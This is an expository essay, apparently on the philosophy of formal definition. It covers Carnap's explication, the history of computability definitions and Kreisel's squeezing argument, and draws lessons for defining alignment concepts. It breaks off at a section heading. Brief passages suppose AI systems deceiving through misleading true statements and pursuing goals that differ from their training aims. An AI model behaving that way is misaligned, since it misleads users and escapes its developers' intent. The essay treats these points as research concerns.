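# Historical formalizations of informal concepts as precedents for AI alignment

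## What it means to formalize a concept, and why alignment researchers look to history

To formalize a concept is to give an exact definition, usually mathematical, of an idea that people had previously explained only with words and examples. Mathematicians and scientists have done this for computation, probability, information and causation, which people used, often successfully, before anyone could define them. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, have proposed definitions for words such as "agent", "deception" and "harm". Calling a formula "deception" doesn't make it the right definition, so researchers need a way to tell whether it is.

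An informal concept is fixed only by explanations and example cases. A formal definition is a proposed replacement that is mathematically exact. An ordinary proof cannot settle whether the two match, though in a few cases one comes close, because a proof needs exact statements and the informal concept is inexact. Many arguments that a definition is correct are arguments that it has the correct extension, which is the set of things a concept applies to. This is a more modest claim, because two concepts can have the same extension but different meanings. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" pick out the same triangles, but a child can understand the first without having thought about angles, and it takes a theorem to connect them.

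### Explication

Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves the same purposes better. Carnap described the method most fully in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides it into two phases. The first is to clarify the informal concept by choosing which use of the word is at issue and describing cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly doesn't. For instance, the logician Alfred Tarski wanted to define "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". The second phase is to construct the replacement and state rules for its use.

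The rules need not be mathematical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* entry gives an easy example, the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. Under this definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto was the only one of the nine accepted planets that did not qualify.

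Carnap judged a replacement for an informal concept by four criteria, each a matter of degree: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. His example was warmth. People began with "warm", moved on to the comparison "warmer than", and ended with temperature, which is a number. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) applies all four criteria to this example. Temperature is similar to the old concept because, in most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, it also has the higher temperature. (On a cold morning, though, a steel railing feels much colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature.) Temperature is exact because thermometers provide explicit rules for applying it. It is fruitful because it appears in general laws such as the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where T is the temperature of a gas, p its pressure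 and V its volume. The law would fail if T were somebody's sensation of warmth. Simplicity mattered least to Carnap, who used it mainly to choose between candidates that did about equally well on the other criteria.

Carnap's similarity requirement lets a new concept differ from the old one even on clear cases. He wrote that "considerable differences are permitted". For example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that excludes them, roughly that of a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, because they could state more laws with it. They were right to make this change, even though nobody had doubted that whales were fish.

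The extensions of the old concept and its replacement need not even overlap, as Brun points out. In set theory, Ernst Zermelo's standard construction defines the number two as {{∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, while John von Neumann's defines it as {∅, {∅}}. These are different sets, so at most one of them could be the number two, but mathematicians can use either for most purposes. The philosopher W. V. Quine made the same point about the ordered pair. A definition of (x, y) just has to ensure that (x, y) = (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition, {{x}, {x, y}}, meets this condition, and so do others. A replacement has to do the work that people did with the old concept, but which parts of that work matter depends on their purposes, so different purposes can justify different replacements.

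Similarity and fruitfulness conflict. A formal definition is worth having if it lets people discover things that the informal concept did not. To do that, it must differ from the informal concept somewhere, and every difference weakens the claim that it defines that concept at all. The paradox of analysis is an older and cruder version of this problem, in which an analysis that has the same meaning as the original is uninformative and one that has a different meaning is incorrect. Carnap avoided the paradox by no longer requiring sameness, but that leaves open how much similarity to give up. Pinder borrows an answer from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, for whom it depends on the aim. Someone who is building a science should take as much fruitfulness as possible and keep only as much similarity as that allows, while someone who wants to understand an existing concept should do the reverse.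 Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation seems to have given up very little of either, which is probably one reason people cite it so often as a model.

### Does an exact replacement change the subject?

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson made the best-known attack on explication in 1963. He argued that to offer an exact scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

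In Pinder's version of a puzzle about warmth, a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and neither person seems to be mistaken. So the plate is apparently neither, and has no property of that kind, which is hard to believe. If we replace "warm" with "has a high temperature", we can no longer state the puzzle, because the plate has one temperature and at least one of the two people has misjudged it. But this doesn't solve the original puzzle, because we still don't know which step of the argument was wrong or why it looked right.

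Carnap replied to Strawson by comparing natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes. For special purposes people make better tools, such as the microtome, which cuts slices thin enough for a microscope. Carnap argued that a bacteriologist who uses a microtome isn't evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Patrick Maher, himself a defender of explication, thought this missed the point, because Strawson's philosopher has a question about ordinary language, whereas the bacteriologist never had one about the pocketknife.

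A better argument available to Carnap was that some puzzles exist only because one ordinary word covers two concepts. His work on confirmation is an example. Scientists say that evidence confirms a theory, and two principles about confirmation sound like truisms. The first is that evidence confirms any claim that entails it, since the claim made a correct prediction. The second is that evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever follows from the claim. Now take any evidence E and any hypothesis H, however unrelated. The claim "E and H" entails E, so E confirms "E and H". But H follows from "E and H", so E also confirms H. The two principles therefore imply that any evidence confirms any hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel had demonstrated this kind of collapse in 1945.

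Carnap solved the problem by defining two concepts of confirmation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on him describes. In the absolute sense, E confirms H when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. In the incremental sense, E confirms H when P(H | E) > P(H), meaning that the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis. The first truism holds for incremental confirmation (leaving aside evidence that was certain beforehand and claims with probability zero) but can fail for absolute confirmation. The second holds for absolute confirmation but can fail for incremental, so neither sense supports the whole argument. Carnap himself had confused the two in parts of the book's first edition, so even an expert could miss the ambiguity. With the two definitions, we can identify the bad step and explain why people accepted it, as Strawson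 asked.

Brun holds that the charge of changing the subject is fair when the informal concept is itself under investigation. Otherwise, the charge amounts to a complaint that the replacement is not similar enough for the purpose at hand. For example, a botanist's definition of "berry" includes bananas and aubergines but excludes strawberries, which is fine for botany but no use to a cook.

Definitions in alignment fall between these two situations. Hardly anyone in the field wants to resolve puzzles about the everyday meaning of "deception", which favors Carnap's attitude, but people want the definition because they worry about things AI systems might do, and they have described those worries in informal vocabulary. Suppose a developer proves that a system never deceives, under a definition that covers false statements but not true, misleading ones. The proof could be correct and the definition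 could yield many more theorems, but the developer would have proved something about a different subject from the one people were worried about. A zoologist who stops classifying whales as fish loses nothing, because whales can still be studied under another name, but a safety argument that excludes misleading truths may leave out the case that mattered without anyone noticing.

### The appeal to history

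Much of the vocabulary of alignment comes from ordinary talk about people, who have goals, seek power, tell lies and accept correction. When we use these words about a person, shared background fills in what they leave open, but we lack that background for a neural network. For example, researchers cannot agree on whether a language model has beliefs, so it is unclear whether the model deceives its user when it produces a false sentence.

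In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the theory of alignment, centred its research strategy on what it called deconfusion. This roughly means making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI considered itself still confused about "optimization", about what it means to aim an AI system at a task, and about how to state the alignment problem.

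One of MIRI's examples shows how hard it can be to state a problem. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board. Intuitively, that is one reason not to fear that they will take over the world, however much computing power they get. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, which raises the question of what such reasoning is. It can't require that the possibilities a system considers literally include reality as physics describes it, because ancient humans reasoned well about the world without knowing that physical equations existed. Perhaps it requires that the system build small internal representations of the whole of reality. That leaves the question of why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a representation and a chessboard doesn't. MIRI had no answer, and suspected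 that the questions were themselves confused.

It also did not expect this kind of confusion to slow developers down. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of intelligence, and humans pursue things that merely correlated with reproductive success, which is why they invented birth control. On this view, developers who train systems by large-scale trial and error could get powerful AI in the same way, with a similar mismatch between what the systems were trained for and what they pursue.

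MIRI drew hope from the history of science. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused by infinity in much the same way as a bright ten-year-old. If 8 plus infinity equals infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets resolved this confusion in the late nineteenth century. In his theory, two sets have the same size when their members can be paired one to one. Adding eight new objects to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on leaves the size of the set unchanged, because the new objects can be paired with 0 to 7 and each old number n with n + 8. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no definite answer, because removing all the numbers leaves none, removing all but eight leaves eight, and removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many. Students can now learn this in an afternoon without being as good at mathematics as Cantor.

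In the other two examples, people were largely right before they could say exactly what they knew. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and, as MIRI tells it, put their content into three lines of mathematics. Archimedes solved problems in integral and differential calculus nearly two thousand years before calculus became a subject that could be taught. In both cases, the argument goes, the field began to advance quickly only when formalization let many researchers share the same intuition accurately.

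A commenter in an older online discussion of AI safety made a related case with examples closer to AI. Claude Shannon's measure of information gave the informal notion of surprise a simple mathematical core. Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that favours patterns short computer programs can generate, did the same for Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. Both rest on idealized assumptions. Shannon's measure, as the commenter described it, assumes that symbols are independent and come from a known distribution. Solomonoff induction needs a device that can tell whether any given program will ever halt, which no computer can do in general. The commenter hoped that a notion like "what the designers would have wanted in this case" might also have such a core, if a more complicated one, and that engineers could then judge practical approximations against it.

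The Solomonoff example is weaker than it looked. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) interprets the approach as an attempt to satisfy two plausible computability conditions on a universal predictor. He shows that the attempt fails by generalizing an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He also treats the approach's purported foundation for Occam's razor as a claim that needs criticism. An elegant definition can impress people for decades while its fit to the informal idea remains in dispute.

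Even if the historical analogies hold for alignment, Cantor, Maxwell and Archimedes are mostly evidence that formal concepts are fruitful and easy to pass on. They provide much less evidence about how people at the time could check that a proposed definition fitted the concept it was meant to replace. The histories of computability, probability, information and causation are more useful because people argued about that question and their arguments survive. Those arguments fall into seven kinds, each of which gives a test for a new definition. The classification is this report's own, though the tests of cases and fruitfulness draw heavily on Carnap.

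- Conceptual analysis: does an argument start from what the informal concept involves and derive the formal definition step by step?
- Agreement: do definitions that people reached independently turn out to have the same extension?
- Squeezing: can one place the informal concept between a sufficient and a necessary condition that a theorem shows to be equivalent, and so prove that its extension is the formal one?
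- Requirements: does exactly one definition meet a short list of properties that the concept must have?
- Cases: does the definition give the accepted verdict on clear examples and on hard ones?
- Fruitfulness: how many useful theorems, methods or predictions does the definition make possible?
- Scope statement: do its proponents say explicitly which part of the informal concept it leaves out?

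## Computability: one analysis and several definitions that agree

People followed mechanical procedures for thousands of years before anyone needed to define exactly what one was. Examples include long multiplication and the truth-table test, which goes through every case to check whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is always true. Logicians call such a procedure an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, a human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

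The third condition sets no limit on working time or paper, so a method can be effective but far too slow to use. Feasible computation is a separate concept. The fourth condition makes the concept of an effective method informal, because nobody had said exactly what counts as ingenuity.

This did no harm until the German mathematician David Hilbert asked a question that depended on it. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann described what they called the main problem of mathematical logic, now usually known as the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". They wanted an effective method that would take any formula of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", and decide whether it is valid, which amounts to deciding whether it is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains why the problem seemed so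 important. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann compared a general decision method to the philosophers' stone, because it would let mathematicians leave proving theorems to labourers. It would also have shown whether arithmetic was consistent, because one could check whether some statement and its negation were both provable.

A positive answer would have needed no definition of "effective method", because anyone who read the instructions could see that a clerk could follow them. Leopold Löwenheim had already found such a method for formulas that mention only properties, such as "x is red", and no relations, such as "x is larger than y". But a negative answer did need a definition, because it is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. John von Neumann suspected in the 1920s that the answer was negative, but admitted he had no clue how to prove it.

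### Three definitions

One natural candidate, the class of primitive recursive functions, had already failed. These are the functions built from a few trivial ones by rules such as working out f(n + 1) from f(n). They include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly every other function that comes up in practice. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that a clerk can calculate but that is not primitive recursive. A definition can therefore be correct on all the familiar cases and still be too narrow.

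Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene developed the next candidate, the lambda calculus, at Princeton. In this notation everything is a function, even a number. The number 2, for example, is λf.λx.f(f(x)), which applies any function f twice. To calculate, one substitutes one expression into another until nothing is left to substitute. A function g on the whole numbers is lambda-definable if some expression turns the numeral for each n into the numeral for g(n) through these substitutions.

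Kurt Gödel defined the general recursive functions in 1934 as those whose values follow from a finite set of equations by substitution. If S(y) is the number after y, addition needs only two equations, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). They give 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

The third definition came from Turing (1936), at Cambridge. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* describes an imaginary machine with a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of conditions. Its condition and the scanned symbol determine what it does next. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition.

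A machine that adds 1 to a number written in strokes needs only two rules. If the scanned square holds a stroke, move one square to the right. If the scanned square is blank, print a stroke and stop. Give it the number 2, as two strokes on an otherwise blank tape, and start it on the first stroke. It finds a stroke and moves right. It finds the second stroke and moves right again. Now it finds a blank, so it prints a stroke and stops, leaving three strokes on the tape. The same two rules work for every number, however large. (Turing's own machines mostly ran forever, because he wanted them to write out the endless digits of real numbers. His first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without stopping.)

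Turing used this definition to prove that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when that machine prints a 0. A machine that solved Hilbert's problem could therefore also tell whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so no such machine exists. The conclusion that no effective method solves the problem either also depends on the Church–Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can calculate anything an effective method can. The converse is easy, because a clerk can follow a Turing machine's rules by hand.

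### How Gödel changed his mind

Church had reached the same negative answer a few months earlier, using his own definition, but had struggled to convince people that the definition was right. When he proposed to Gödel, probably in 1934, that effective calculability was lambda-definability, Gödel regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and suggested starting instead from axioms that stated the generally accepted properties of effective calculation. In 1935 Church announced a version of the thesis that used recursive functions, Gödel's own idea, but Gödel was not convinced that they covered every possible kind of recursion.

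Church and Kleene then proved that the lambda-definable functions and the recursive functions are the same. In 1936 Church offered the equivalence of two such different and natural definitions as evidence for his thesis. Turing learned of Church's work while preparing his own paper for publication, and added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition agreed with Church's. Kleene recalled, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's formulation. Gödel later called Turing's analysis "most satisfactory". Church wrote in a review that it made the identification with the ordinary notion of effectiveness "evident immediately".

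Church had an argument besides the agreement between definitions, but it had a gap. He supposed that to calculate a function is to derive its values in a formal logic, one effective step at a time. He interpreted "effective" to mean that each step has to be recursive, and from there he could show that the whole calculation is recursive. But whether effective steps are always recursive was very close to the original question, and he supported the claim mainly with examples. Wilfried Sieg, a historian and philosopher of logic, calls this the "stumbling block" in Church's argument. Church still needed an account of what a single step can be.

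### Turing's clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing made a series of assumptions about what such a person could do during a calculation.

The clerk writes symbols on paper, which we can assume is divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. Turing assumed that a one-dimensional strip would do as well as a sheet, because two dimensions are convenient but never essential. This assumption is one of the weaker points in his analysis. Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, thought Turing had argued for it "much too briefly", and Sieg and John Byrnes later generalized the argument to cover two-dimensional paper.

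The number of different symbols is finite. If there were infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little, and the clerk would confuse them. In a footnote, Turing made this exact by defining the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The restriction matters little, because the clerk can always use a sequence of symbols in place of a new one, as we do when we write seventeen with the digits 1 and 7.

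There is also a limit, B, on how many squares the clerk can take in at once. Turing's evidence is that the reader cannot tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. For a similar reason, each new square the clerk looks at must be within some fixed distance, L, of one he was just looking at. Turing granted that a mathematician can jump straight to a theorem many pages back if its number is small, but finding Theorem 157767733443477 would take a series of steps, comparing numbers figure by figure and perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

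The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols he is looking at and his state of mind. Only finitely many states of mind matter, again because, Turing argues, some of an infinite number would be too similar to tell apart. A clerk who needs to keep track of more can write it down. Finally, any operation can be broken into simple ones, each of which changes at most one symbol in a square the clerk is looking at or shifts his attention to nearby squares.

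Given all this, we can build a machine that has one condition for each of the clerk's states of mind and scans B squares at a time. An ordinary Turing machine can simulate this machine by taking several smaller steps for each of its steps, so a Turing machine can do anything the clerk can do.

The phrase "state of mind" has worried people most, but Turing offered a way to do without it. In his alternative, a clerk leaves after every step and forgets all about the work, so he must first write a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then completely determine the state of the calculation, and both are only marks on paper.

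Gödel later objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. This may be true of mathematicians, but it doesn't seem to apply to the clerk, who follows a fixed, finite list of instructions. Gödel had drawn this distinction himself, writing elsewhere that whether humans have finite procedures that are not mechanical has nothing to do with whether Turing defined "mechanical procedure" correctly.

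This is conceptual analysis in the sense of the first of the seven tests. Turing derived the formal definition from what calculation involves, so a critic who rejects the result has to say which assumption is false. This derivation doesn't prove the thesis, because its assumptions rest on what we know about clerks. Turing said that all arguments for the thesis were bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Eighteen years later he wrote that propaganda was more appropriate than proof for a closely related claim.

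### What agreement between definitions shows

The American logician Emil Post independently arrived at almost the same model as Turing, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and makes or erases a mark in each. Church had presented his identification of effective calculability with recursiveness as a definition. Post replied, also in 1936, that it should be a working hypothesis, and that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". A stipulated definition can't be wrong, so nobody has a reason to keep testing it. Post thought the identification, if it held up, was a discovery about the limits of human mathematical power, more like a law of nature than a convention.

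According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kleene's 1952 survey gave three kinds of evidence for Turing's definition, besides Turing's own analysis and some arguments from symbolic logic. The first is that every effectively calculable function that anyone had examined turned out to be Turing-computable. Turing had begun this work by showing that his machines could compute π, e, all real algebraic numbers (the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients) and the real zeros of the Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves. The second is that every known way of making new calculable functions out of old ones has a counterpart for machines. For example, if one machine computes f and another computes g, we can build a machine that computes f(g(x)). The third is that all the attempted definitions agree. Later definitions, including Markov algorithms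 and register machines, have picked out the same functions.

The second kind of evidence is stronger than it may look. If the known methods of construction never lead outside the class, a counterexample would require a new kind of calculation, though Gandy pointed out that some genius might still invent one. A list of successful examples alone doesn't show that functions unlike those on the list also belong to the class. The primitive recursive functions once had a good list too, but they turned out not to include every computable function.

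The evidence people cite most often is that the definitions agree. This rules out the possibility that they depend on accidents of notation, since we would then expect a definition based on substitution and one based on paper tape to differ somewhere. Gödel came to think this agreement remarkable. In 1946 he said that Turing's computability was the first "absolute" definition of an interesting epistemological notion, meaning one that did not depend on the formalism chosen. What is provable or definable, by contrast, varies with the formal language.

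However, an equivalence proof shows only that the definitions are either all correct or all wrong. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what excluded a systematic error, and agreement alone does not exclude one. The risk is greatest when the definitions have a common origin. In 1935 there were two definitions, both based on substituting expressions into one another, and Church, Kleene and Gödel had discussed the problem together at Princeton, so both could have left out the same kind of calculation. Gödel first objected before the equivalence was proved, but by Kleene's account the proof did not persuade him either. This seems reasonable, because he wanted to know why no calculation could fall outside the class, and the proof showed only that two doubtful definitions described the same class.

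Once Turing had given a reason to believe one definition was correct, the equivalence proofs extended that reason to the others. Agreement among definitions is therefore much stronger evidence of correctness when at least one of them has independent support. Without such support, it is mainly evidence that the definitions describe some natural class, which may or may not be the one people were asking about.

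### From clerks to machines

The definitions were attempts to describe what a person can calculate by following rules, so their agreement is not evidence about every possible machine. The computer scientist Allen Newell drew too broad a conclusion when he took their equivalence to show that all attempts to formulate a general notion of mechanism lead to the same class of functions.

Gandy pointed out in 1980 that Turing's argument doesn't cover machines in general, because the limits on the clerk come from human eyesight and memory. A machine might print any number of symbols at once. He replaced Turing's assumptions with four principles for discrete, deterministic mechanical devices, based partly on the physical assumptions that parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. One principle limits the number of types of basic part. Another, local causation, requires that what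 happens to each part depend only on its immediate surroundings. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a device obeying the four principles can, even if the device performs a vast number of operations in parallel.

The physical limits are essential. If a machine could carry out each step in half the time of the step before, it would complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. It could then simulate every step of any Turing machine and report whether that machine ever stopped, which no Turing machine can do in general. Gandy knew that his theorem did not cover analogue machines or machines in a Newtonian world, where signals can be arbitrarily fast.

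The harder cases are machines that Gandy meant his principles to cover. István Németi and colleagues have described a device that uses the slowing of time by gravity to find out whether a given Turing machine ever stops. It is discrete and deterministic, and its designers argue that it is consistent with accepted physics, but it does not obey Gandy's principles. His theorem is still correct, but the claim that every discrete deterministic machine satisfies its premises has failed. Whether anyone could build such a device is an open question in physics. Much of the support for the definition of "computable" concerned human clerks and does not extend to machines.

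### Computation as deduction

In 2013, Saul Kripke tried to do without assumptions about eyesight and memory. He treats a calculation as a kind of mathematical argument in which each step follows logically from the instructions. If the instructions are "put 2 in r" and then "add 3 to r", it follows that r ends up as 5. He adds Hilbert's thesis, the premise that the steps of any mathematical argument can be expressed in first-order logic with identity.

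Gödel had proved that whenever a conclusion follows from premises in first-order logic, there is a formal proof of it. Turing had shown that a machine can list all the formal proofs. So a machine can calculate f(7) by going through the proofs until it finds one whose conclusion has the form "f(7) = n", and then printing n. This argument avoids the gap in Church's because it uses a specific logic with known rules.

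Kripke thought this made the thesis a corollary of Gödel's theorem, but it does so only for someone who already accepts Hilbert's thesis, which is itself a claim that an informal notion, mathematical argument, fits a formal one. (Hilbert might not have accepted it, since he regarded the stronger second-order logic as indispensable.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the first step applies to any string of instructions, including ones that no clerk could carry out. Still, the argument is valuable because its premises have little in common with Turing's, and someone who doubts that the clerk has finitely many states of mind may have no objection to first-order logic.

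### Which notations count?

Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing analysed what it is to compute a function of numbers. Turing machines work on strings of symbols, not numbers. For example, a machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape computes 2n if n strokes stand for n, but 2n + 1 if n + 1 strokes stand for n, which is also a common convention.

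This causes a problem if someone picks a strange notation. Give each sentence of arithmetic a code number, and consider the numbers of the sentences that are provable from the standard axioms. If the axioms are consistent, no Turing machine that uses ordinary notation can decide whether a given number is one of these. Now let the strings with an even number of strokes name the numbers of provable sentences, in ascending order, and let the strings with an odd number of strokes name all the other numbers. A machine can now decide by checking whether the number of strokes is even. A clerk could do the same without breaking any of Turing's rules, because the rules cover only how symbols are handled, not what they mean.

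This notation is useless, as Rescorla agrees, because nobody could compute which number a given string stands for. But if we therefore allow only notations that a clerk can mechanically interpret, we use the concept of computing a number to define computation. If we instead insist on one particular notation, such as strokes, we get the right functions but don't describe what all numerical calculations have in common, since the Babylonians calculated in base 60.

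The best reply comes from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who allows a notation if there is a mechanical way to get from the numeral for any number to the numeral for the next one. This condition concerns only strings, so Turing's analysis applies to it without circularity. It is a natural requirement, because we use numerals for counting. It also excludes the strange notation, because a clerk who could always find the next numeral could work out which number any numeral stood for by counting up from the numeral for 0 until he reached it.

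Rescorla concedes that this comes much closer to a satisfying analysis, but offers a counterexample. In a notation that gives some numbers several names, it can be easy to find a name for the next number and still impossible to work out which number a given name refers to. We can repair the condition by also requiring a mechanical test of whether two numerals name the same number. Rescorla replies that we accept the repaired condition only because we can see that it makes the numerals readable, so readability is still the more basic idea.

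That may be right about the meaning of "computable", but it doesn't change which functions are computable. With the repair, Shapiro's condition allows exactly the notations that it should, and the functions computable in those notations are the recursive ones. The circularity charge therefore counts against the claim that Turing captured the whole meaning of numerical computation, but hardly at all against using his definition to prove what cannot be computed. The difficulty doesn't arise for Hilbert's problem, which is about formulas, because formulas are already strings.

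## Squeezing arguments: proving that a formal definition fits an informal concept

Turing thought that any argument for the Church–Turing thesis would appeal to intuition in the end. Kleene went further, claiming in 1952 that nobody can prove the thesis because effective calculability is a somewhat vague notion (quoted in Dershowitz and Gurevich, *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, 2008).

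Mathematicians prove things about vague notions. In *Squeezing arguments*, Smith (2010) gives the example of the textbook proof that some computable functions are not primitive recursive. A clerk can list all the primitive recursive functions of one number, f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, by working through their possible definitions. Now let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. The clerk can calculate d(n) by finding the nth function on the list, working out its value for n and adding 1. But d differs from every fₙ at the number n, so d is not on the list. The proof needs only the fact that a clerk can calculate d, which nobody doubts, so it never has to define "a clerk can calculate".

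A squeezing argument uses facts of this kind to fix the whole extension of an informal concept. Call the informal concept I. We look for an exact concept S that is clearly sufficient for I, so that every S is I, and an exact concept N that is clearly necessary, so that every I is N. Writing |X| for the extension of X, we have

|S| ⊆ |I| ⊆ |N|.

The boundary of I may be blurred, but it lies between the sharp boundaries of S and N. If we can prove that every N is S, then |S| ⊆ |I| ⊆ |N| ⊆ |S|, so all three extensions are the same and the boundary of I is sharp too.

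A squeezing argument needs a sufficient condition and a necessary condition that are easy to accept for different reasons, and a theorem, which may be hard to prove, that the two are equivalent. Most concepts don't allow this. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, so "tall" has a precise sufficient condition and a precise necessary one, but they aren't equivalent because many men are between five and seven feet. We can narrow the gap, perhaps to between five foot eight and six foot three, but to close it we would have to choose a single height, and then it would no longer be obvious that everyone above it is tall and everyone below it isn't.

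### Kreisel's argument about validity

Kreisel, the logician who had asked what ruled out a systematic error in the definitions of computability, made the first squeezing argument in the 1960s, and the philosopher Hartry Field later named it. Kreisel's argument concerns which arguments in first-order logic are valid because of their form. Informally, an argument is valid in this sense if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever we suppose the world contains and whatever we take the names and predicates to stand for.

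The argument "everyone trusts someone, so there is someone whom everyone trusts" is invalid. If "everyone" means every natural number and "trusts" means "is smaller than", the premise is true, because every number is smaller than some other number, but the conclusion is false, because no number is larger than all the numbers. Logicians call such a reinterpretation a countermodel, and one is enough to show that an argument is invalid.

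This explanation of validity is vague about which collections of things we may use. In the modern textbook definition, the objects of a countermodel must form a set. But set theorists also reason about all sets at once, and there are too many sets to form a set. The definition therefore leaves open whether an argument with no such countermodel could still lead from a truth to a falsehood when it is about all sets, but Kreisel's argument rules this out.

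Here S is the property of having a proof in a standard system of first-order logic. Every provable argument is valid, because each rule of the system preserves truth under any reinterpretation, and so does a chain of such steps. We can see this without an exact definition of validity. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) reports Kreisel's historical evidence for this, which is that logicians recognised Gottlob Frege's rules as valid when they had forgotten Bernard Bolzano's earlier definition of consequence.

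N can be the property of having no countermodel in the natural numbers. Every valid argument has this property, because an argument with such a countermodel is plainly invalid. People who disagree about enormous collections can still agree about this, since none of them doubts that we may reason about the natural numbers.

Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in 1929, closes the gap. In the form needed here, it shows that any argument with no countermodel in the natural numbers has a proof, so every N is S. (This is for logic without a sign for identity. With one, we must also allow countermodels that use only some of the numbers, because "there are at least two things" is true of the natural numbers but is not a truth of logic.) The arguments valid in the informal sense are therefore exactly the provable ones. The textbook definition has the same extension, because it lies between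 the same two conditions. If an argument fails for the collection of all sets, it also fails for the numbers.

Kreisel thought it important that the completeness theorem can be proved from weak assumptions. If its proof had relied on the existence of very large sets, people who doubted that such sets exist could have rejected the squeezing argument too. Dean and Kurokawa explain that logicians later proved the theorem in a weak formal theory of numbers and sets of numbers.

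### What a squeeze starts from

Field presented Kreisel's argument as showing that the intuitive notion of validity has the same extension as the technical one. Smith thinks this claims too much, because there is no single intuitive notion. For example, in "the cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules", the premise can't be true without the conclusion, but ordinary ideas about validity conflict over whether that makes the argument valid. They also conflict over whether every statement follows from a contradiction, as in classical logic, or whether premises must be relevant to what follows from them. If we tried to squeeze these ideas directly, we would fail at the claim that every provable argument is valid, because classical logic has a proof of "the moon is made of cheese" from "it is raining and it is not raining", and many people would refuse to call that valid.

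Smith therefore separates three levels:

- the raw idea, a jumble of examples and rough explanations
- a sharpened concept that is still informal, such as validity in virtue of form
- exact concepts, such as provability in a particular system.

The squeezing argument shows that the sharpened informal concept has the same extension as the exact ones. It doesn't show that this extension matches the raw idea. To get from the raw idea to "valid in virtue of form", we have to decide that relevance doesn't matter and that "water" and "H₂O" are not logical words, which makes the argument about the cup invalid. We can give reasons for these decisions, but other people can sharpen the same raw idea differently with equally good reasons. These decisions belong to the clarifying phase of Carnap's explication, and we can't settle them with a theorem. Surprisingly, we can stop sharpening early, because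 the extension is fixed even if we never say how large a collection of things may be.

Kreisel would probably have resisted some of this. According to Dean and Kurokawa, he was interested in the notion of validity that mathematicians had used since at least the mid-nineteenth century, and he denied that it had been vague before anyone related it to exact definitions. This is compatible with most of Smith's point, because nineteenth-century mathematicians had already done much of the sharpening by practising one kind of reasoning. But it also means that the argument can't persuade anyone to adopt classical logic. The philosopher Stephen Read has pointed out that someone who prefers another logic can make the same squeezing argument with that logic's rules, if that logic has its own completeness theorem.

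### Squeezing computability

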